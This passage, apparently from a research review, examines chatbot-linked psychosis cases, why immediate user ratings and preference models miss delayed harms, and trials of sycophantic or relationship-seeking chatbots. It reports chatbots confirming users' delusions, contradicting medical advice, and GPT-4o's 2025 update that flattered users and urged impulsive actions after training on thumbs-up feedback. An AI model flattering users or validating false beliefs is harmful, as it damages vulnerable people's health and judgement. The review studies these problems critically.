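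The man contacted several politicians, behaved more and more erratically and eventually agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Examinations found no drug use or physical illness that might explain his condition. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time. Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But bipolar disorder often first appears in early adulthood, and people with no family history can have a first episode of mania, so one such case cannot rule out coincidence.

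Other cases have developed over days to months, and often have more than one possible cause. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews the published reports. In one, a 26-year-old woman who was taking stimulants came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after about two sleepless nights with GPT-4o. Her symptoms returned after she stopped her antipsychotic medication and kept using the chatbot, so either might explain the relapse. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur, whose log of thousands of messages began three months before she came to hospital. She also had a fever, a fast pulse and a week of total insomnia, which raised the possibility of a physical illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*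 (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was brought on by drugs, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) examined how often clinicians see such cases. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, they looked for AI-related keywords and then read the notes. They found 28 people whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of all the patients.

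Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients with psychosis who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. With only 28 patients, the 61% is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 42% to 76%). At least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had a history of psychiatric medication, since 25 of all 28 patients did, so a first psychotic episode does not mean that someone was previously well.

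The 0.013% does not measure the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominator is people in mental health care, many of whom may never have used one, and the count includes only cases that a clinician asked about and wrote down. The figure is also hard to compare with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, although Bergson and colleagues say the two agree. They counted patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week.

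### Cause, accelerant or symptom

Doctors disagree about what the chatbot contributes in these cases, and the answer may differ between patients.

| Explanation | What would have happened without the chatbot | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the illness | The person would have stayed well | More people develop psychosis as chatbots, or especially agreeable versions of them, spread |
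| The chatbot speeds up or worsens the illness | The person would have fallen ill later or less severely | People fall ill younger or more severely, but no more of them do so over a lifetime |
| The chatbot merely features in the illness | The person would have had much the same illness, with different delusions | Sleep, mood or speech changes before chatbot use rises, and the rate and severity of psychosis stay the same |

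Sarma takes the third explanation seriously. One of his patients takes many showers during manic episodes, which are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Heavy chatbot use might be a similar sign. Technology has often featured in delusions. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Sarma also thinks a chatbot might bring on an episode earlier or make it worse, but he considers it unlikely that one could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability.

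The Vanderbilt records fit the second explanation best. The researchers judged that the chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion. However, the researchers inferred this from clinicians' notes, which can rarely establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

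Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to randomly assign people to an agreeable or a sceptical chatbot and see who becomes deluded, although this would be the most direct test. Researchers could instead use sudden changes to a model, which reach all its users at once regardless of their mental health. If agreeable chatbots cause psychosis, first episodes should become more common among users after a model becomes more agreeable, and less common after the company corrects it. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. However, chatbot use was also growing then, and clinicians were probably becoming more likely to ask about it.

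Knowing whether the symptoms or the long conversations came first would also help. Morrin and colleagues want patients to be able to donate transcripts that researchers can link to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. At the University of California, San Francisco, Sarma's group is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs, which it will compare with what doctors know about their mental health. The chatbot would be a less likely cause if timestamps showed that a patient had stopped sleeping a week before the long conversations began, but it would remain a possible cause if the conversations came first.

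If all-night conversations are only an early symptom of mania, they can still help forecast who is about to become ill, but a chatbot's choice between two replies would make almost no difference to whether that person does.

### Judging the course of a conversation

Developers usually test safety by grading one reply, or the last reply in a short script. Morrin and colleagues compare this to an alcohol programme that helps only people who are already jaundiced. They argue that testers should assess the whole conversation, because the harm may build gradually.

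A test of only the final reply would give the same grade to two conversations that both end with the chatbot suggesting that the user see a doctor about their sleep. Yet the chatbot could have expressed doubt as soon as the user mentioned a secret mission in one conversation, and spent 200 messages confirming the mission in the other.

A test of a whole conversation would record when the first worrying sign appeared, whether the user's certainty was rising, and whether the chatbot corrected a false claim or repeated it. Many existing multi-turn tests last about five turns, but harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. Morrin and colleagues suggest checking the short tests against much longer conversations. Researchers can run some of these tests with simulated delusional users, but Morrin and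 colleagues also want to ask real people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, and then find out how they slept.

The argument is persuasive up to a point, because the final reply alone does not show how a belief developed. But Morrin and colleagues do not test whether scoring the whole conversation predicts illness better than scoring the final reply. This would be hard to test because the illness is rare.

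### How rarity limits prediction

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users develops a delusional episode each month, and that a detector reads everyone's conversations in advance. It has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who will become ill. Its specificity is 99%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of the people who will not. All three figures are hypothetical. Among one million users:

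- 100 people will become ill. The detector flags 90 of them and misses 10.
- 999,900 people will not become ill. The detector flags 1% of them, or 9,999 people.

The detector flags 10,089 people, of whom 90 will have an episode. Nearly all of its alarms are therefore false, even though a flagged person's risk of an episode, about 0.9%, is 89 times the average.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and 8% of all alarms would then be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.991%. It may be easier to concentrate on people at higher risk. In a group where 1 in 100 becomes ill each month, about 48% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

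Whether a 1-in-112 chance is high enough to act on depends on the action. Suggesting a break and some sleep would do little harm to the other 111 people, but closing their accounts or calling their families could do a lot.

The rarity of these episodes also makes forecasts hard to check. At the assumed incidence, a forecaster who always predicted "no episode" would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every case. By the usual standards of statistical power, a randomised trial to detect whether one chatbot doubled the monthly risk, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, would need about 235,000 people in each group. Researchers could run smaller trials by measuring something more common, such as growing certainty or lost sleep, but they would first have to show that it predicts who becomes ill.

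## Why ratings of single replies miss later effects

A test that grades only a chatbot's last reply can miss a false belief that grew over hundreds of messages. The ratings that developers use in training have a similar weakness, because people give them within seconds or minutes of reading a reply, before most of the harms described so far could appear.

### From a rating to a trained chatbot

When the woman with the silent friend taps thumbs-up, the developer can store the conversation so far, the reply and her approval. A hired rater usually produces a slightly different record, by reading a conversation and choosing the better of two replies. Developers call the model that learns to predict such choices a reward model or preference model. In the standard version, it gives each reply a score, *r*, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

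P(rater prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(history, a) − r(history, b)])

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that the rater prefers *a* is 50%. If *a* scores one point higher, it is 73%. When developers adjust the chatbot to raise its scores, they normally add a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The formula for the causal effect of a reply includes the history, the two replies and the later outcome, Y(t+h). The ratings data include the history and the replies but not the later outcome. If two people approve of the same warm reply, and one calls her friend the next morning while the other lies awake for a week, the reply gets the same label in the training data both times.

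The record also shows little about how replies add up. A rater who sees only the woman's third evening cannot tell that she has asked the same question twice before. Even if the developer later learned that she had got worse, it would struggle to tell which of several hundred replies had contributed. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and argue that training ends up relying on whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect. OpenAI acknowledges that danger can be similarly hard to recognise, because the signs can be spread across messages that each look ordinary.

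Pooling the ratings also hides who was affected. If reassurance would help 90 people out of 100 and start the other 10 checking compulsively, a reward model trained on everyone's choices will tend to favour reassurance for all 100, unless something in the conversation identifies the 10. Hired raters are even further removed from these effects, because the replies they rate don't affect their own lives. Other people affected by a conversation, such as a friend of the user who may lose the friendship because of it, don't rate the replies at all.

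Developers also train on signals other than approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. But a signal for correctness or safety doesn't measure later outcomes either, unless someone has designed it to.

### Bad advice that people rated highly

The best experimental evidence that people can approve of advice that isn't good comes from studies of interpersonal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute, such as one over household responsibilities, and read a single reply. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where users had judged that person to be at fault. In the third experiment, participants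 discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic reply or chatbot, which endorsed what they had done, or to a critical one, which disapproved of it. Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how good the advice was. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change their own behaviour, and the researchers combined these answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

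| Sycophantic minus critical, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, adviser described as AI or human (801 people) | Own past conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

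After sycophantic advice about a dispute, people were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the advice's quality 9% to 15% higher and trusted the adviser more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about half of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism. A developer who collected only the quality ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic replies were better.

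In the second experiment, AI wrote all of the replies, but some participants thought that a person had written the one they read. They rated its quality 0.64 points higher than participants who were told that it came from AI, but it had no detectably greater influence on their judgement of the dispute.

An important weakness of the comparison is that it had no neutral adviser, so sycophancy may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was instructed, before it knew what the user had done, to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants in the third experiment may also have been right about their own conflict, which would have given them good reason to dislike the critical chatbot and no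 reason to apologise. The imagined disputes partly avoid this last problem, since Reddit users had agreed that the person was at fault.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a neutral adviser would have been hard to create, because people often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. In a separate test of 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

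The experiments measured only immediate outcomes, with no follow-up a month later to ask whether participants had apologised. They show that a quality rating can miss an effect that is already present when the person gives it, but they don't show whether that effect lasts.

### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They focused on conversations that could give people false beliefs, or in which people left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In some of the worst cases, Claude told users that their suspicions of being stalked were "CONFIRMED", or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

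The researchers used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each of the three problems. In a check of 350 grades from 50 conversations, it gave the same grade as a human labeller 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Because there are only four levels, the second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

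Across 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The researchers then used the same grading on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

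The results were more mixed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This makes sense because someone who has sent a disastrous message may know about it within the hour, whereas someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy feels better informed. The low ratings for regretted actions are also partly a result of the method, since expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for.

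The study was not an experiment, so we can't tell whether people preferred the risky replies to safer ones they might have received. Users who seek confirmation may give higher ratings in general. The data include only people who chose to rate a conversation, and "potential" is a model's judgement of what might happen, which nobody checked by following up with users. Failed coding requests probably don't explain the pattern. They could have lowered the average rating and made personal conversations look good by comparison, but the researchers found the same pattern in every domain.

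Sharma and colleagues also tested whether this approval would carry over into training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies choose among them. The replies it chose were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies picked at random. On these prompts, the preference model did not amplify the problem, as the thumbs-up data might suggest it would, but it did not correct it either.

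### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raw user approval influenced ChatGPT more directly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably increased sycophancy because they can favour agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to contribute in some cases.

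Before release, the model's scores on OpenAI's standard sets of prompts generally looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. Those users seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same signals that favour an agreeable model in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had become too agreeable.

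Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The company chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, early use, including user feedback, had shown the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might help if people tire of flattery, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues the chatbots' appeal did decline over repeated sessions. But even long-term satisfaction is not the same as wellbeing.

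OpenAI did not report what would have happened without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem the signal caused. OpenAI also did not publish evidence on whether users were worse off afterwards. The episode is better evidence about testing, because OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and still released the model because people liked it, even though its experts had noticed something odd.

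### What expert raters can and cannot add

Clinicians know that comforting replies can do harm. If they replaced ordinary raters, they might catch some of what users miss, such as the endorsing that members of the public overlooked in the study by Chi and colleagues. But clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is.

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on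 the quality. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor.

The psychiatrists disagreed because they had different views of what a chatbot should do. One gave high marks for setting boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4. Averaging their scores for those 163 replies would produce a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

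The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, and least about replies on ADHD. But the disagreement was fairly modest in absolute terms, with scores typically about half a point from their joint average. The intraclass correlation can be low partly because the replies were similar in quality, leaving few real differences for raters to agree on.

Other studies have found better agreement between clinicians. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so they did better than chance but still disagreed often. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of suicide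 safety, and their agreement was 0.77 after correction for chance. They judged whole conversations about one well-defined danger, which may be easier than scoring the empathy of a single reply.

Even perfect agreement among raters would not show that they were right about what happens next. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. In a 2005 study by Corinne Hannan, Michael Lambert and colleagues, therapists at a university counselling centre predicted which of their 550 clients would end treatment worse off than they began, after being told that about 8% of clients usually do. Forty clients deteriorated, but the therapists named only three people and were right about one. A statistical rule based on clients' regular questionnaires identified most of the 40, though it also wrongly flagged some other clients.

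Those therapists had met their clients, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's reply knows only what the user typed. The rater also normally has to say only which reply is better, without predicting how it will affect the user.

Users know more about their own lives, but they also misjudge their future feelings. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts, and have often found that people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them. In a 2008 study by Paul Eastwick and colleagues, students whose relationships ended were less distressed than they had predicted. A break-up is a much bigger event than a chatbot's reply, and this research doesn't show how well people would forecast the effect of a conversation. But it gives some reason to doubt that asking users "Will this help you next month?" would solve the problem.

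### When people are wrong even in hindsight

Waiting before asking for a rating helps only if people can tell what affected them. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a programme to prevent delinquency that began in Massachusetts in 1939, researchers matched boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would receive help. Counsellors visited the 253 boys in the treatment group about twice a month, for five years on average. Many of these boys also received tutoring, medical care or places at summer camp. The other 253 boys received nothing from the programme.

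About 30 years after the programme ended, the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the men who had been in the study. Two thirds of the treated men who answered a questionnaire said that the programme had helped them, and some thought it had saved them from a life of crime. But in 1978 McCord reported that the treated men had done no better than the untreated men on any outcome examined, and had done worse on several, including committing a second crime and showing signs of alcoholism. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance could explain some of these differences, and a follow-up published in 2019 found no significant difference in how long the two groups had lived. The evidence that the programme failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

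These men judged late enough to know how their lives had turned out, but they did not know how their lives would have gone without the counsellor. Chatbot users have the same problem. Hindsight feedback, a rating given after a reply's consequences are known, could reveal a message that someone regrets sending. It would be less useful when a person's mood changes slowly and they blame work, or when they recover but would have done so anyway.

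### What immediate ratings do well

Immediate ratings are still useful, partly because they are easy to collect in large numbers. Sharma and colleagues had more than half a million ratings, while OpenAI's clinicians reviewed 1,800 replies and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had about 2,000 participants. For many requests, the user can also see straight away whether the chatbot succeeded. Anderson and colleagues, who want chatbots to offer a mode trained for long-term wellbeing, accept that preference training works well when the question is whether a reply followed instructions, explained something clearly or produced working code. Raters can also mark down factual errors and open cruelty when they recognise them. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI maintained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

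No one has shown that ratings mislead in every kind of emotional conversation. Cheng and colleagues studied disputes in which the alternative was outright criticism, and the thumbs-up data show only that some risky conversations are popular. A reply that comforts someone after a bereavement may earn a high rating and also help them for weeks. To find out how often high ratings and lasting benefits go together, researchers would need ratings and later outcomes from the same people, and some random variation in the replies they received.

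The likely errors in ratings depend on how a reply feels at the time. A lecture or an abrupt refusal hurts immediately, so users can mark it down, and preference training should make such replies rarer. Reassurance and agreement feel good at first, so ratings would tend to encourage both even where they do harm. The same bias could discourage replies that are unpleasant but useful. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one user was angry when ChatGPT advised him to seek help but later accepted the advice. He would probably have given the reply a thumbs-down while he was still angry.

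## Trials that vary how the chatbot behaves and what people discuss with it

Randomised trials can show whether the kinds of reply that people like also leave them better off days or weeks later. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) argues that automated tests cannot replace these trials. The tests can detect persuasive or affectionate text, but its effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and how long they keep talking.

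These trials hold a style or topic constant for the whole study, so they measure the average effect of many replies and don't isolate the effect of a single reply.

### A month with a warmer or cooler chatbot

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to set a chatbot's warmth precisely and keep it there. A steering vector is a list of numbers, which they added to the model's activations (the values it computes internally as it processes text). A written instruction such as "be friendly" is unreliable because the chatbot may comply if a user asks it to act more like a tool.

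To find the right numbers, they collected about 16,000 pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair was written to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or taking a personal interest, and the other was formal and detached. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. A multiplier, λ, controlled how much of the vector they applied. At λ = 1 they added the full vector, at 0 they left the model unchanged, and at −1 they subtracted the full vector, which made the replies coldest.

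The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. When simulated users demanded a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model's relationship-seeking score changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only written instructions changed by about four points.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Any effect of the warmer chatbots could therefore come partly from their agreeing more with users.

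In their month-long trial, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants one of five values of λ from −1 to 1. They also randomised the topic (emotional or political) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the others. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between them at any stage. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how engaging people would find the relationship-seeking chatbots a month later.

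People found the chatbot most appealing at a moderate setting (λ = 0.5) and liked the warmest version less. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, fairly close to the most appealing setting.

### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can still crave cigarettes after no longer enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues suspected that liking and wanting might also diverge in chatbot users, and that this could be an early stage of emotional dependence, in which someone feels a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it.

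They measured liking with the ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting by asking people each Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This separation distress was 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking chatbots. It rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, and slightly faster with the warmer chatbots. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

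Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. This may reflect an attachment that had been growing unnoticed, or ordinary regret at the end of a study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed.

The researchers also looked for behavioral signs of attachment. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% said goodbye.

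| Outcome (0 to 100 unless stated) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
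| Emotional health after a month, in SD | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.06 |

The ratings in the first six rows are averages over the month. By the end of the month, people who had discussed emotional topics relied on their chatbots more than people who had discussed politics, even though they had found them less helpful.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's liking scores and another to their separation distress, to see how often liking and wanting diverged within individuals. Both lines rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more over time without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers called a signal of dependency forming.

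That last pattern was more common with relationship-seeking chatbots. The researchers expressed the difference as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The risk was about 4.3 percentage points higher with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one, or one additional case for every 23 people. There was also one additional case for every 23 people who discussed emotional topics rather than political ones. For people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with people who had neither.

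"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. A person falls into the dependency group if their enjoyment declines and their sadness on Fridays rises, however slightly. Someone whose enjoyment fell by two points and whose sadness rose by three would qualify, even if they had lost no sleep and avoided no friends. The round number also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers tested only whether relationship-seeking chatbots increased the risk, and got a p-value of 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05, the conventional limit for significance. The evidence for the combination is stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

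### Effects on health after a month

Before and after the month, participants completed the WHO-5 and short questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to either outcome. For emotional health, the estimate was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This makes even a small average effect over a month unlikely, but it is compatible with a slower effect, or with harm to a few people and benefit to a few others. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood immediately after talking, but that benefit shrank over the month.

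The topic did make a difference. People who had discussed emotional matters finished 0.06 SD worse off than people who had discussed politics. This gap could mean that emotional conversations did harm, that political ones did good, or both.

To choose between these explanations, Kirk and colleagues used a separate study of 1,506 people who had a single session with a chatbot and filled in the health questionnaires about a month later. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than this group, by 0.09 SD, while people who had discussed emotional matters for a month differed from it by only 0.01 SD. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm.

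This explanation is much less secure than the 0.06, because people were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who agree to one. The month-long group also had a daily paid task for four weeks, which could have improved their mood whatever the chatbot said. The 0.09 figure may contain a misprint too, since the published confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.25.

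The same weakness affects the study's finding that people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. Within the single-session study, the researchers did randomly assign λ and the topic, and neither affected emotional or social health a month later.

The 0.06 has another possible explanation. People in the emotional group recorded their mood before and after every conversation, while people in the political group recorded their opinions on policy. Paying attention to their mood for a month might change how people answer a questionnaire about it, regardless of the chatbot's effect.

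### Three weeks of agreement

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on interpersonal disputes compared sycophantic advice only with criticism and measured the effects within minutes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that addressed both limitations. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas.

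All three chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. GPT-4o tends to side with the user even without instructions to do so, so the researchers made the neutral version by adding a second step that removed any validation from its replies. They chose dilemmas in which agreement might be harmful, such as whether to end a friendship or how to justify neglecting sleep. The effects may be smaller in everyday conversations.

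People felt better and more understood after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. But over the three weeks, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD). The two groups spent about as much time with other people, so there was no sign that chatbot use displaced that time. Their emotional wellbeing did not detectably differ.

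The researchers think people came to judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

That analysis is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the researchers randomised the chatbots but not the gap. Someone who fell out with a friend for unrelated reasons, for example, would feel both less satisfied and less understood by people. The researchers checked one rival explanation, that the sycophantic chatbot had turned users against the people they were discussing. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, though 12 conversations might.

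Social satisfaction was also a secondary outcome. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for asking AI instead of close friends and family for advice clearly changed, by 0.19 SD. Participants did not become less humble about their opinions, more inclined to think themselves above average, or detectably less understood by other people. The fall in satisfaction remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

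In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### A trial whose findings changed

An earlier trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI shows how easily such results can be misread. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports on 981 people who used GPT-4o for four weeks. Each person had one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine conditions. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on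 AI and problematic use of it.

In the first version of the paper, voice chatbots seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, though this advantage faded in heavy users, and personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier. The version revised in October 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any condition on the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between conditions. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

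News reports and later papers have often cited the first version, but its claims about voice and personal topics did not hold up. One possible reason is how the early analyses handled the amount of use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, links voice to better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". This control compares people who used the chatbot for equally long, which can undo the benefit of random assignment.

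Suppose talking aloud is so easy that ordinary people do it for ten minutes a day, while only unusually lonely people type for that long. If the researchers compare ten-minute talkers with ten-minute typists, they are comparing ordinary people with lonely ones, so voice will look better for wellbeing than typing even if it has no effect.

The remaining result, that heavier users fared worse, is not causal evidence either, because participants were randomly assigned a chatbot but chose how much to use it. For example, a participant whose partner leaves in the second week might talk to the chatbot more to fill his evenings and end the month lonelier, as he would have without the chatbot. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start would not help, because the break-up happened later.

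The revised version also links greater trust in the chatbot and greater attraction to it with more emotional dependence, and the same caution applies. Heavy use may still help predict who will get worse, but researchers would have to assign daily limits at random to learn whether such limits would help.

### Advice that people follow without lasting benefit

A chatbot could affect people weeks later by persuading them to do something, even if they soon forget the conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 British adults, who each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants discussed a question of health, career or relationships in eight of the nine conditions, and hobbies and interests in the ninth. They reported back two to three weeks later.

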